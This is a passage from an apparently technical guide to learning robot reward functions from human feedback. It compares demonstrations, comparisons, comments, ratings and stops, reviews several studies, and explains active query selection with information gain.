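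In another experiment, a program varied the reasons, picking each feature with a probability proportional to the exponential of its contribution to the reward gap. If the person in the cup example prefers the low path to the short one, distance contributes 1.8 to the gap, height 0.1 and speed −0.5, so the program would give distance as her reason 78% of the time. After training on 2,000 comparisons for each of three tasks, the learned reward ordered 66.3% of pairs correctly in a fourth task not used in training, compared with 54.7% without reasons. Neither result is good, since guessing gives 50%. No people took part in any of these experiments, and Hwang and colleagues acknowledge that real reasons may be noisy or costly to obtain.

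### What a demonstration is about

A demonstration, like an unexplained comparison, can be ambiguous. If the person guides the arm around a laptop, she may be protecting the laptop or keeping the arm near herself. *Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek et al., 2025) uses instructions to resolve this ambiguity for a robot that carries a coffee mug. The robot's state consists of 19 numbers, including the position and rotation of its gripper and the positions of a person, a laptop and a table. For the instruction "Stay away from the laptop", only six matter: the three coordinates of the gripper and the three of the laptop.

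The language model GPT-4o reads the instruction and marks the relevant numbers. During training, the method adds random noise to the other numbers and penalises any resulting change in the learned reward. This has a similar effect to reducing the number of features. In the earlier calculation for comparisons, the number of answers was proportional to the number of features minus one, so reducing the features from 19 to 6 would reduce the answers by a factor of 3.6. That is only a rough guide to demonstrations and neural networks, but the measured reduction was similar. In simulations, a method that received the same instructions without the marks needed up to 4.7 times as many demonstrations to reach comparable accuracy.

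The researchers also trained on 1,200 demonstrations that two experts gave on a real arm, covering 50 different preferences. Compared with the method without marks, regret was 44.8% lower with GPT-4o's marks and 59.4% lower with perfectly correct marks. GPT-4o's errors therefore removed about a quarter of the improvement that perfect marks gave.

Vague instructions lead to more errors. Of the numbers that GPT-4o marked, 79% were relevant when the instruction was clear, but only 53% were when it was just "Stay away" or "Table". The researchers then had a newer model, GPT-5, work out what the person meant by comparing the demonstration with the shortest path between the same two points. GPT-5 got the meaning right 76% of the time on average, and the share of relevant marks rose to 71%. This test covered only six simple preferences, and the researchers trained on the most accurate of five attempts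 at clarification.

Results also depend on how strictly the learning method follows the marks. Deleting all the unmarked numbers worked poorly with GPT-4o's marks, especially as the number of demonstrations grew, probably because the robot couldn't recover relevant numbers that GPT-4o had left unmarked. If the method applies a penalty instead of deleting numbers, the demonstrations can still correct for a wrong mark.

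### Instructions and descriptions

A comment can tell the robot what to do or what the person values. Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2022), in *How to talk so AI will learn*, call these instructions and descriptions, and compare them in a model of mushroom picking. There are nine kinds of mushroom with six features, such as being green or striped, and each patch offers three of the nine kinds, which makes 84 possible patches. A speaker who knows the rewards sees the first patch and says one thing to a listener. It can be one of nine instructions, each naming a mushroom, or one of 30 descriptions, each giving one feature a value from −2 to 2. The listener then picks one mushroom from each of H patches. The average value of what the speaker said is

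(1/H) × (reward in the first patch) + (1 − 1/H) × (expected reward in a later patch)

When H is 1, instructions are better than descriptions and achieve the highest possible average reward. But the mushroom named in an instruction appears in only 28 of the 84 patches, and in the others the listener has to choose at random. A description helps in any patch where the mushrooms differ in the feature it describes, so descriptions are better when H is large.

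"Take the low path" is enough for a robot arm to make today's delivery, but it doesn't help at a new table that has no such path, where "distance matters most to me" would still apply. A project that wants a reusable reward should therefore ask people what they care about, even if telling the robot what to do fixes its current mistake faster.

Descriptions are especially informative in this model because they include a number. If each of the six weights has one of five values, there are 15,625 possible reward functions, and six descriptions identify the right one. By the earlier halving argument, it would take at least 14 error-free comparisons to do the same. However, few people could say that greenness is worth exactly 2 to them.

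Sumers and colleagues also model a listener who asks why the speaker chose those words. This listener treats an instruction as evidence about the reward and infers something about the features a description leaves out. These inferences depend on whether the speaker was thinking of the current patch or of later ones, so the listener estimates that too. In an online experiment, their model predicted what people said, and this listener could recover people's reward functions.

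### When text saves exponentially

Xu, Nie and colleagues (2025), in *Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees*, study a learner that acts, receives text about its actions and never sees its reward. The learner keeps every hypothesis about the task that is consistent with the text so far. They measure the task's difficulty by the longest sequence of actions in which the reward of each new action is still uncertain after the text about the earlier ones. This measure adapts the eluder dimension from Wang and colleagues' bound for comparisons.

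The paper's main example is a mathematical solution with several steps, but the same reasoning applies equally well to the arm that chooses among four directions at each of twenty steps. Suppose exactly one path is right and all others earn nothing.

| Feedback after each attempt | Difficulty grows with | Four directions, twenty steps |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the whole path is right | directions^steps | about a trillion |
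| The first wrong step | directions × steps | 80 |
| The first wrong step and its correction | steps | 20 |
| The whole correct path | a constant | 1 |

These numbers leave out constant factors. The first row is so large because the arm learns almost nothing from "wrong" when nearly every path is wrong. If the person points out the first wrong step, the arm can correct one step at a time, with at most four tries for each. This reduction depends on having this kind of reward. When the reward is a weighted sum of three known features, the eluder dimension is only about three even without text feedback, so there is no exponential term for text to remove.

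Text that only repeats "right" or "wrong" doesn't reduce the amount of feedback needed, and random text makes learning impossible. Xu and colleagues prove that, by their measure of difficulty, learning from text is no harder than learning from rewards if the text distinguishes any two hypotheses at least as well as rewards would. Text from a polite person who praises every delivery doesn't meet this condition. Their guarantee for the learner also requires that the candidates include the true hypothesis and that the learner can tell whether a hypothesis fits the text. The text can be noisy, as long as no other hypothesis fits it better on average than the true one.

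Even then, the guaranteed progress is slow. Without further assumptions, the bound on total regret after T rounds grows as T^(3/4), compared with √T for standard methods that see the reward. Halving the average regret per round can therefore take 16 times as many rounds, rather than four times as many. Xu and colleagues achieve the √T rate when the measure of fit between text and hypothesis has a suitable mathematical form.

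*Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shows that text can help a language model find answers that earn a known reward. The model solved 37% of a set of logic puzzles after ordinary reinforcement learning, and 80% or 88%, depending on the method, after training that also used written critiques. Another language model wrote the critiques, and the researchers already had a reward function that scored every answer. These gains therefore don't indicate how many comments it takes to learn an unknown reward function.

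### When the system misreads a comment

Misinterpreting a comment can do lasting damage if the system treats its interpretation as fact. *Constraint Tree Exploration for Learning from Language Feedback* (Li, Jiang and Li, 2026) proposes a method, TRACE, that tests each interpretation first. If someone rejects a film by saying "I wanted something from the 90s", TRACE suggests several films from the 1990s and adopts that decade as a requirement only if no reply contradicts it.

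In a simulated film task, TRACE succeeded 90% of the time, while the best method that adopted every reading immediately succeeded 23% of the time. When the researchers replaced half of the readings with false ones, TRACE's success rate fell by a third, to 60%, and the other method's fell by about two-thirds, to 8%. TRACE's robustness depends on detecting contradictions reliably. In a version that used comments only to detect contradictions, replacing the rule-based detector with a language model reduced the share of runs that found an acceptable list of films from 57% to 21%.

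The tests also take up the user's time. With one test per requirement, TRACE needed 4.4 rounds of feedback on average and succeeded 65% of the time. With up to five tests and a limit of 60 suggestions, it succeeded 86% of the time.

Li and colleagues also prove bounds on how many candidate requirements the method has to test. If a comment shows only that the current guess is wrong, the bound grows with the number of candidates. If comments can name the violated requirement, the bound grows with K/p, where K is the number of true requirements and p is the chance of correctly extracting a missing one from an informative comment. With three true requirements and 95% confidence, naming lowers the bound only when there are more than about 100 candidates, even if p is 1, because the constants in the theorems are so large.

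In experiments with the code-breaking game Mastermind, naming helped much earlier. It reduced the average number of tests from 9.1 to 3.9 with nine candidates, and from 50.8 to 18.1 with 60 candidates.

### A feature without a trade-off

TRACE learns a list of requirements, which doesn't specify how much speed the arm should give up for more distance. Yang and colleagues' comments have a similar weakness. If all comments stand for steps of the same length, "farther from me" shows only that distance has the largest weight and that this weight is positive. One-sixth of all directions of the three weights fit that description, including some that are 80° away from the true weights (1, −1, 3).

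Words that express amounts may not help much either. Training the shared space pushes every comment towards a step of about the same length, so "slightly farther" and "much farther" may have nearly the same effect.

The robot can infer the trade-off from when she starts to comment on something else. Suppose a path is 0.2 closer to her than she would like and 0.6 too high. Correcting the distance would add 3 × 0.2 = 0.6 to the reward, and correcting the height would add the same. If she chooses comments as the simulated people do, she is equally likely to say "farther" or "lower", and those equal odds show that distance matters three times as much to her as height. But each comment is then a choice between two options, so it carries no more information than a comparison. By the standard-error formula, measuring the difference between the two improvements to within 0.1 takes about 400 such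 comments. The robot also has to know which path she has in mind, which a comparison doesn't require.

The extra information in comments is therefore most useful before the robot has learned which features matter. A person could also state a trade-off directly, such as "go half as fast if that keeps the cup ten centimetres farther away". Yang and colleagues' method takes comments about one aspect at a time, so their results don't show whether a robot would learn the right weights from a sentence like this.

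## Choose the kind of feedback, or a mixture

Comparisons, demonstrations and comments all draw on the same hours of human time. Which kind is most efficient depends partly on whether the project counts signals, minutes or bits, and the answer can change with the measure even in a very small task.

### One demonstration or 15 comparisons

Suppose the robot arm can carry the cup along any of 16 paths with unrelated rewards, and the person never makes a mistake. If she demonstrates the best path, the robot needs no more feedback. If she instead compares two paths at a time and the robot drops the worse one, finding the best path takes 15 comparisons. At four seconds each, which is in line with the times Christiano and colleagues measured, the comparisons take 60 seconds. Suppose the demonstration takes 50 seconds, which is an invented figure.

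| | One demonstration | 15 comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Signals | 1 | 15 |
| Human time | 50 seconds | 60 seconds |
| Information about the order of the paths | 4 bits | 15 bits |
| Information per minute | 4.8 bits | 15 bits |

The demonstration takes fewer signals and less time, but the comparisons provide more information. The extra 11 bits describe how some of the losing paths compare with each other, which matters only if the best path becomes unavailable. More bits per minute therefore doesn't mean that the robot will be ready sooner. If guiding the arm took her 90 seconds, though, the comparisons would also save time.

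A demonstration isn't always the most informative kind of feedback either. In the earlier example with three paths, the robot had to find out whether the person's weights were cautious (1, −1, 3) or hurried (3, −1, 1). If both are equally likely and she is noisily optimal, a demonstration gives the robot 0.14 bits on average. A choice between saying "Keep away from me" and "Hurry up" gives it 0.16 bits, and a comparison of the low path with the short one gives it 0.19. The demonstration is the least informative because she sometimes takes the wide path, and the robot learns little when she does, since a cautious person takes it 35% of the time and a hurried one 24%. Demonstrations give much more information than comparisons only when there are many paths to choose from and many possible rewards.

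When kinds of feedback carry similar amounts of information, the better choice is the one that takes people the least time to give. If a comparison takes four seconds, a one-minute demonstration has to replace at least 15 comparisons to be worth collecting. In the study by Yang and colleagues, people typed a comment slightly faster than they answered a comparison.

### Small budgets and unlimited ones

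Demonstrations left the least ambiguity in the five-query test by Larian and colleagues, but comparisons left the least with unlimited feedback. The three paths for the cup show why. The table gives the share of all possible directions of the weight vector that still fit the feedback of a person who makes no mistakes.

| Feedback | Directions that remain |
|---|---|
| One comparison | 50% |
| One demonstration | 37% |
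| Any number of demonstrations | 37% |
| Comparisons of all three pairs | 32% |

One demonstration of the low path shows that it is better than the other two, and repeating the demonstration adds no information. The demonstrations don't show whether the wide path is better than the short one, so weights of (0, −1, 0), which only penalise height, still fit them. If something blocks the low path, an arm with those weights takes the short path and gets a true reward of 1.6, when the wide path would have given 2.6. A single comparison of the wide and short paths would have prevented this.

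Larian and colleagues prove that when the reward is a weighted sum of features, the complete set of comparisons leaves no more ambiguity than the complete set of perfect demonstrations, because every inequality that a demonstration implies could also come from a comparison. The comparisons leave less ambiguity if at least one comparison of two inferior trajectories adds an inequality that the demonstrations don't imply. The same argument applies to corrections, where a person changes the robot's path and so shows a preference for the new path over the old one from the same start, and to emergency stops, which show only that staying put is better than carrying on.

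This result doesn't mean a project with a limited budget should prefer comparisons. When the researchers varied the number of signals from one to 20 in a small grid, a single demonstration left a narrow set of rewards, and more demonstrations changed it little. It took about 15 to 20 comparisons to narrow the set as much. At four seconds each, that many comparisons take 60 to 80 seconds, so a demonstration longer than that would have saved no time in this grid. Corrections and stops still left wide sets of rewards after 20 signals.

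The result also depends on the person never making mistakes. A noisily optimal person sometimes takes the inferior paths too, so enough of her demonstrations would show which of the inferior paths is better. If those paths are much worse than the best one, she will rarely take them, so it would take many demonstrations to find out.

### A good selection can matter more than the kind

Larian and colleagues also tested whether learned rewards work in new environments. They generated 50 layouts of a grid with the same reward function, kept ten for testing, and did the same for a second world that contained lava. A teaching program picked the layouts and feedback signals that together ruled out the most reward functions. On the test layouts, the learned rewards led to zero regret in the plain grid and almost none in the lava world, whichever kind of feedback the program used. Randomly selecting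 the same number of signals led to higher regret.

Demonstrations needed the fewest layouts. Averaged over the two worlds, the program used 4.9 layouts for demonstrations, 6.9 each for comparisons and corrections, and 8.9 for stops. This is a further advantage of demonstrations if each environment takes a lot of work to set up, as it would with a real robot arm.

With random selection in the lava world, emergency stops worked better than comparisons. The stops tended to come just before the agent entered the lava, which was by far the worst thing it could do. Two random trajectories rarely differed in whether they touched lava, so most comparisons gave no information about the lava.

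The teaching program had access to the true reward, unlike a robot that asks questions. Its results therefore show how few signals can be enough with a well-informed teacher, and real projects will probably need more.

### Ratings and stop signals

Ratings and stops are easy to collect because a person only has to watch one run at a time. Baur and colleagues combine them with comparisons and demonstrations in MAVRL (Multi-Feedback Amortized Variational Reward Learning). Each kind of feedback needs a formula for the probability of a signal given the reward.

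For ratings, the method assumes that the person's impression of a trajectory is its reward plus some random noise, and that she turns this impression into a number using fixed cutpoints. The probability of a rating k is

P(k) = F(c_k − R) − F(c_{k−1} − R)

where R is the trajectory's reward, F is the logistic function from the Bradley-Terry model, and c_{k−1} and c_k are the cutpoints on either side of rating k. Suppose there are five ratings and the cutpoints are 1, 2, 3 and 4. The wide path, with a reward of 2.6, then gets a 3 with a probability of 24%, a 4 with 20% and a 2 with 19%. The cutpoints don't have to be evenly spaced, since a person may give a 5 only to nearly perfect behaviour.

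The formula for stops assumes that a supervisor loses patience as mistakes add up. A mistake here is the reward that an action gives up compared with the best action available. At each step, the probability of a stop is

1 − exp(−λ × accumulated mistakes)

where λ is the supervisor's strictness, and earlier mistakes fade by a factor ρ at every step. With λ = 1, an action that gives up 0.5 leads to a stop with a probability of 39%. If the robot gets away with it and repeats the mistake, the probability is 63% for a supervisor who forgets nothing (ρ = 1) and 42% for one with ρ = 0.1, the value in the experiments. A run without a stop is also evidence, because it suggests that none of the actions was very bad.

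### Four kinds of feedback in six simulated tasks

Baur and colleagues tested the method in three small grids and three standard control tasks. One grid has a cliff, one gives a reward only at the goal, and one has traps. The control tasks are swinging up a double pendulum (Acrobot), balancing a pole on a cart (CartPole) and landing a spacecraft (LunarLander). Programs supplied all the feedback, in the following amounts.

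| Tasks | Comparisons | Demonstrations | Ratings | Stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grids | 64 | 1 | 64 | 256 |
| Acrobot and CartPole | 256 | 4 | 256 | 64 |
| LunarLander | 1,024 | 32 | 1,024 | 256 |

The researchers then trained a policy on each learned reward and measured how much true reward the policy earned. In the results below, 0 stands for random behaviour and 100 for a policy trained on the true reward. A score can exceed 100 because that policy isn't perfect. Every number is an average of ten runs.

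| Task | Comparisons | Demonstrations | Ratings | Stops | Best pair | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cliff | 20.4 | 62.6 | 41.3 | 37.4 | 72.8 (ratings, stops) | 90.8 |
| Goal only | 4.9 | 65.0 | 35.0 | 35.0 | 75.0 (demonstrations, stops) | 70.0 |
| Traps | 49.7 | 15.6 | 60.5 | 56.1 | 76.2 (ratings, stops) | 83.1 |
| Acrobot | 53.3 | 99.5 | 97.9 | 87.6 | 99.3 (demonstrations, ratings) | 98.8 |
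| CartPole | 64.7 | 26.5 | 69.8 | −1.3 | 97.7 (comparisons, ratings) | 87.5 |
| LunarLander | −3.8 | 115.6 | 3.6 | −22.2 | 55.7 (demonstrations, stops) | 80.4 |

The best kind of feedback depends on the task. Demonstrations are the best single kind in four tasks but do badly with the traps and in CartPole, where ratings are best. Using all four kinds never fails badly, which is useful when nobody knows in advance which kind suits the task, but it is clearly the best choice in only two of the six tasks.

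In LunarLander, two demonstrations were enough for a score of 108.9, while 1,024 comparisons did no better than random behaviour. A person would need 68 minutes to make that many comparisons at four seconds each, so the two demonstrations would save time even if each took half an hour. But a single demonstration gave a score of only −0.2. The demonstrations also came from a trained policy, and a person might need a lot of practice to land the spacecraft at all.

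Adding other kinds of feedback made this result much worse. Two demonstrations together with 1,024 comparisons scored 4.5. The paper suggests that the extra feedback may act as noise in tasks where local rewards are misleading.

### Good behaviour with a poor reward

For the grids, Baur and colleagues also measured the EPIC distance between the learned reward and the true one, which is 0 for equivalent rewards and 0.71 for uncorrelated ones. In the cliff grid, demonstrations led to the best behaviour of any single kind of feedback but the least accurate reward, with a distance of 0.646. Comparisons led to the worst behaviour but the most accurate reward, at 0.521. This fits the difference between small and unlimited budgets. A demonstration shows the robot where to go and little else, whereas random comparisons are spread over the whole grid but may not determine which route is best.

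The smallest distance in any grid was 0.432, for all four kinds of feedback in the grid with traps. It corresponds to a correlation of about 0.63 with the true reward, so even the best of these learned rewards was rough. A behaviour score of 83 doesn't measure how closely the learned reward matches the true one.

The researchers also trained new policies on the learned rewards after changing the environments. They made actions fail at random in the grids, changed the proportions of the pendulum in Acrobot, and added wind and stronger gravity in LunarLander. Performance fell more slowly with rewards learned from all four kinds of feedback than with rewards learned from a single kind or with a policy that imitated the demonstrations. If the reward has to work after changes like these, a mixture is more useful than the results in the original environments suggest.

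### The same number of signals

The comparison between one kind of feedback and four isn't entirely fair, because the mixture in the grids contains 385 signals and the ratings alone only 64. Baur and colleagues also report results for other budgets, so readers can compare equal numbers of signals.

| Feedback | Cliff | Goal only | Traps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 comparisons | 29.7 | 15.0 | 72.2 |
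| 128 ratings | 75.0 | 75.0 | 91.9 |
| 128 stops | 8.4 | 25.0 | −15.2 |
| 64 comparisons and 64 ratings | 49.5 | 20.0 | 74.2 |

In all three grids, an even mixture of comparisons and ratings did better than comparisons alone but worse than ratings alone with the same budget. In the grid with traps, 128 ratings even did better than the 385 signals of all four kinds.

Mixing two kinds of feedback helps when each supplies information that the other can't. With the traps, one demonstration scored 15.6 and 128 stops scored −15.2, but together they scored 72.9. The demonstration showed the way to the goal, and the stops showed which places to avoid. A reward learned only from stops gives the robot no incentive to go anywhere.

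The ratings may have succeeded because of how the simulation produced them, though. The program sorted the clips into five equal groups by their true reward and rated each group without errors, so each rating carried 2.3 bits of information. The comparisons were noisy, and the noise depended on the average reward per step. If the total rewards of two ten-step clips differed by 1, the program picked the better clip only 62% of the time, so its answer carried about 0.04 bits. People make errors when they rate clips, and they can't sort clips into equal fifths before they have seen them all. Before choosing ratings, a project should have people rate some clips twice and check how often the ratings agree.

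The results also show signs of chance. In all three grids, two demonstrations scored lower than one, and in the cliff grid the score fell from 62.6 to 32.0. A difference of a few points between two mixtures isn't a good reason to pick one over the other.

### How much weight each kind gets

One way to combine several kinds of feedback is to learn a separate reward from each kind and then combine the rewards. Baur and colleagues place *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (Metz, Geiszl and colleagues, 2025), a large study of combining feedback types, in this group. But the separate rewards may have different scales. Suppose one model gives the low path 3.0 and the wide path 2.6, and another gives them 20 and 26. Their average favours the wide path because the second model's numbers are larger, even if that model is less reliable.

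MAVRL instead learns one reward to explain all the feedback. Its formulas determine how much each signal counts, so nobody has to set those weights by hand. But the formulas include assumptions about how careful people are, which act as weights on the signals. For example, suppose a person demonstrates the low path, which suggests that her weights are cautious, but then prefers the short path to the wide one, which suggests that they are hurried. With a carefulness of β = 1 for both signals, the probability of the cautious weights is 46%. Assuming that she is more careful when she demonstrates, with β = 3, raises it to 79%.

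If these assumptions were correct and the calculation exact, extra feedback would never make decisions worse on average, because the robot would give weak evidence little weight. The drop in LunarLander from 108.9 to 4.5 must therefore come from wrong assumptions, approximations or the training of the policy. One possible cause is that the training objective averages over the signals of each kind before adding the kinds together, whereas an exact calculation would count every signal separately. Averaging gives two demonstrations the same total weight as 1,024 comparisons, and adding more signals of one kind doesn't give that kind more influence.

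It's therefore sensible to learn a reward from each kind of feedback alone as well as from the mixture. If the mixture does worse than one of its parts, the project should check the assumptions before collecting more feedback.

### Demonstrations first, then comparisons

An older method, DemPref (2019), combines demonstrations with comparisons. The person first gives a few demonstrations, which the robot uses to make a rough estimate of the weights. The robot then chooses comparisons to reduce the remaining uncertainty. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (Bıyık, Losey and colleagues, 2020) develops the method further.

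The paper proves that collecting demonstrations before asking questions yields at least as much information as the reverse order. Suppose a robot is learning how much better the window route is than the door route, the gap is somewhere between 0 and 1, and the person never errs. A demonstration will show whether the gap is above 0.5. If the robot asks its question first, the best question is also whether the gap is above 0.5, so the demonstration adds nothing and the total is one bit. If the demonstration comes first, the robot can ask a question that splits the remaining half, and the total is two bits.

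The proof relies on the person giving the same demonstration regardless of when she gives it, while the robot can adapt its questions to what it already knows. This is convincing for a single question. With several questions, the proof also requires the robot's later questions to be informative as a set. DemPref picks them one at a time, and according to the paper, this procedure has no guarantee for the total amount of information. The theorem also doesn't establish whether a demonstration is worth the time it takes, only that a project should collect it early if it collects it at all.

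Bıyık and colleagues tested DemPref in simulations and in two studies with people and a real robot arm. They compared it with methods that use only one kind of feedback and methods that use both in a different order. They report that DemPref learned rewards more efficiently and that people preferred it.

They also describe situations where demonstrations are a poor guide. A robot arm with many joints is hard to steer, so a demonstration may show what the person could manage instead of what she wanted. People may also want a robot to behave differently from themselves. Bıyık and colleagues cite a 2017 study by Basu and colleagues, which found that people preferred a self-driving car to drive more timidly than they did. More demonstrations would only add evidence for the wrong style, but asking people to compare a bold drive with a timid one would reveal their preference.

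### Matching the feedback to the project

None of these experiments compares written comments, comparisons and demonstrations from the same people. Baur and colleagues and Larian and colleagues used programs instead of people. The ten people in the study by Yang and colleagues gave comments and comparisons but no demonstrations, and DemPref combines demonstrations and comparisons without comments. The choice therefore depends partly on what each can express. Comments can name a feature missing from the robot's model, demonstrations can show a whole solution, and comparisons can measure a trade-off or rank two bad options.

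A short pilot can fill some of the gap. A few people could spend equal time on each kind of feedback, and other people could then judge the behaviour that each learned reward produces. Testing the rewards only on unseen comparisons would favour the reward learned from comparisons, because it was trained on the same kind of question.

The table is a starting point for the pilot. The advice on stops comes only from simulations, and ratings need the consistency check before anyone relies on them.

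| What is known about the task | Who can demonstrate it | Must the reward transfer? | What to collect |
|---|---|---|---|
| The features that matter | The users, easily | No | A few demonstrations |
| The features that matter | The users, easily | Yes | Demonstrations in several environments, then comparisons that include poor options |
| The features that matter | Nobody, or only badly | Yes or no | Comparisons, or ratings if people give them consistently |
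| Only some of the features | The users | No | Comments or reasons to find the missing features, then a few demonstrations |
| Only some of the features | The users | Yes | The same, followed by comparisons in several environments |
| Only some of the features | Nobody | Yes or no | Comments or reasons, then comparisons to measure the trade-offs |
| A few actions would be disastrous | The users | Yes or no | Demonstrations, plus stops during runs in a simulator |
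| No list of features is possible | A few experts | Yes | Demonstrations until the behaviour is competent, then comparisons of what the system produces |

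## Choose which questions to ask

Answering a comparison takes a person a few seconds, even if the robot could have predicted her answer. Active query selection avoids wasting that time by using earlier answers to find questions whose answers are still uncertain. It is especially useful for comparisons because, as Bıyık points out in *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (2022), each one provides little information. If people never erred, ten well-chosen comparisons could be as informative as a thousand random ones. With noisy answers, most reported reductions in the number of comparisons are between twofold and fivefold, although one recent experiment showed a reduction of more than tenfold, with a thousandfold reduction projected.

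### Halving a circle

Suppose the cup's reward depends only on speed and distance. The ranking of paths then depends only on the direction of the two weights, so every possible ranking corresponds to a point on a circle. An error-free comparison cuts the circle along a line through its centre and shows which half contains the true weights. If each line bisects the remaining arc, n answers leave an arc of 360°/2ⁿ, or about 0.35° after ten.

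When the lines point in random directions, the arc left after n answers averages 360°/(n + 1), which is 33° after ten answers and 0.35° after 1,023. A random question narrows the arc only if its line crosses it, which happens one time in four when the arc is 45° wide and one time in twenty when it is 9° wide.

In the table below, the person's weights are 1 for speed and 3 for distance. The robot already knows that both are positive, so it starts with an arc of 90°. In each question, the robot asks whether she would accept a path that is faster by 1 (the full range of speeds) but brings the cup closer to her.

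| Closer by | Error-free answer | Distance weight ÷ speed weight | Remaining arc | Chance of this answer with noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | No | Above 1 | 45° | 88% |
| 0.41 | No | Above 2.4 | 22.5° | 56% |
| 0.20 | Yes | 2.4 to 5.0 | 11.3° | 60% |
| 0.30 | Yes | 2.4 to 3.3 | 5.6° | 52% |

### What noise does to the saving

The last column of the table comes from the Bradley-Terry model. A question that halves the arc splits the remaining candidates about evenly. As the candidates get closer to the true weights, the person becomes nearly indifferent between the options in such a question. The chance that she answers all four questions without error is only 15%, so a robot that deleted half of the arc after each answer would probably delete the true weights. The robot instead has to lower the probability of the weights that don't fit her answers.

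Some kinds of error do much less damage. In the version of the model where a person answers at random 10% of the time, someone who is otherwise perfect gets 5% of questions wrong, however close the options are. Each answer then carries up to 0.71 bits instead of 1, so the robot needs about 1.4 times as many questions, but its error can still shrink exponentially.

Under the Bradley-Terry model, the person's answers become nearly random when two options are almost tied, but these near-ties are still the best questions for the robot to keep asking in the long run. By the standard-error formula, n such questions leave a typical error of about 34°/√n in the direction of the weights, so an error of 1° takes about 1,200 answers and 0.5° takes about 4,700. Random questions with differences of the same size take about three times as many at either accuracy. With noisy answers, choosing the questions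 therefore reduces the number needed only by a constant factor, whereas the saving would be exponential without noise.

How much choosing questions well reduces the feedback needed depends on the task. In the earlier example with ten features and weak preferences, the reduction would be a factor of only 1.3, because most random pairs are already close to ties. It can be far larger if random questions rarely test a feature that matters.

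### Volume removal and information gain

Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017), in *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, extended the idea of halving to noisy answers. Their method, volume removal, multiplies the probability of each candidate set of weights by the chance of the observed answer under it, without rescaling afterwards. The probability that disappears is the removed volume. If p̄ is the chance of picking the first option, averaged over all the candidates, the expected removal is

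1 − p̄² − (1 − p̄)² = 2p̄(1 − p̄)

This is largest when p̄ is 50%. In a driving simulation, the method learned the reward faster than methods that don't actively choose their questions. It was also tested with people.

*Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) identified a flaw in the formula. If the two options are identical, p̄ is also 50%, so a question that can't teach the robot anything gets the highest possible score. The paper explains that volume removal works in practice only because the search for the highest-scoring question usually gets stuck on a more useful one first.

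They choose questions by information gain instead:

information gain = H(p̄) − average of H(p) over the candidates

Here p is the chance that the person picks the first option under one candidate, and H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) is the uncertainty of the answer in bits. H(p̄) is the robot's uncertainty about what she will say. The formula subtracts an average, which is her own uncertainty when she answers. A good question is therefore one she can answer easily but whose answer the robot can't easily predict.

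The table applies both formulas to the earlier choice between cautious weights (1, −1, 3) and hurried weights (3, −1, 1), each with a 50% probability. The last column is used with ensembles, discussed below.

| Question | First option, if cautious | First option, if hurried | Volume removed | Information gain | Variance of the prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide path or an identical copy | 50% | 50% | 0.500 | 0 bits | 0 |
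| Wide or short | 73% | 31% | 0.499 | 0.13 bits | 0.044 |
| Low or wide | 60% | 50% | 0.495 | 0.01 bits | 0.002 |
| Low or short | 80% | 31% | 0.494 | 0.19 bits | 0.061 |

Volume removal ranks the useless question first and the most informative one last.

Near-identical options cause the same trouble. In one example from *Asking Easy Questions*, a robot has to learn how fast a person wants it to reach for a plate, and any speed from 0 to 10 metres per second is equally likely to be her favourite. Asking her to choose between 4.9 and 5.1 splits the possibilities in half, but she can't tell the two speeds apart. If the reward falls by 1 unit for every metre per second away from her favourite speed, this question yields 0.007 bits of information. A choice between 2.5 and 7.5 splits the possibilities in the same place and yields 0.74 bits, about a hundred times as much.

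Bıyık and colleagues report that information gain led to faster learning than volume removal in several simulated environments. In a user study that included a real robot, people found the questions chosen by information gain easier. The two methods need about the same amount of computation. Information gain can also account for burdens such as the time a question takes to answer, by subtracting a penalty from the question's score.

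This preference for easy questions is consistent with the result that near-ties are the best way to measure a reward gap, because the most useful questions change during learning. At the start, the candidate weights are far apart, so a question can be easy under each candidate and still separate them. Later, the remaining candidates are all close to the true weights, and only near-ties separate them. In the simulations, the questions chosen by information gain were particularly easy at the start of learning.

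### Questions about what the demonstrations missed

Information gain depends on what the robot already believes, so a robot that is confident and wrong can fail to ask the question it most needs to ask. Suppose careless demonstrations have left the robot 95% sure of the hurried weights when the person is really cautious. It now expects to gain 0.03 bits instead of 0.13 from asking her to choose between the wide and short paths, so other questions may look better. If it does ask, the person has to pick the wide path four times in a row before the robot considers the cautious weights more likely.

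*Asking Smarter Questions* addresses this problem by first identifying what the teacher neglected. People who teach a robot can't pay attention to everything at once, so someone might keep the cup away from the laptop but forget how close it comes to herself. An earlier method from the same group detects such neglected features from statistical patterns in the demonstrations. The new method uses this diagnosis to edit the robot's beliefs, a normal distribution over the weights, before the robot asks any questions.

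- For features that the person demonstrated well, it keeps the estimate and its uncertainty.
- For neglected features, it discards the estimate and treats all weights as equally plausible.
- For features that a language model considers irrelevant, it keeps the weights close to zero.

Most of the remaining uncertainty is then about the neglected features, so ordinary information gain picks questions about them. In two simulated tasks with one or two neglected features, editing the beliefs raised the true reward of the paths the robot ranked highest by 13.0% after five questions and 11.3% after ten, compared with information gain from the unedited beliefs. The largest gain in any setting was 30.8%, after four questions. But if the diagnosis wrongly lists a well-taught feature as neglected, the robot discards good information and starts from a worse position.

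The robot can also tell the person which feature it is unsure about and ask her to focus on it. In simulations with one neglected feature, this helped for the first few questions, but then the learned reward got worse. If she considers only her own distance from the cup, the robot can't learn from her answers how to weigh distance against the other features.

Twelve people tried the method on a simulated coffee-carrying task and answered ten questions for each neglected feature. The edited beliefs and the explanations both improved the learned reward significantly, and they worked better together than their separate effects would suggest. Explanations also made the questions easier to answer. But the researchers gave the method the correct list of neglected features and told the participants the robot's objectives. The study therefore shows how well targeted questions work once the neglected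 features are known, but not how often those features would be identified correctly with real users.

### Planning all the questions in advance

Adaptive questions are awkward when hundreds of people answer in parallel, because the next question has to wait for the last answer. Optimal design instead decides in advance how often to ask each question. Mukherjee, Lalitha and colleagues (2024), in *Optimal Design for Human Preference Elicitation*, choose the shares π that maximise

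log det(Σ πᵢ zᵢzᵢᵀ)

where πᵢ is the share of answers that go to question i and zᵢ is the list of feature differences between its two options. The determinant (det) is zero if there is some direction of the weights that no question tests, and it grows as the questions cover all directions better.

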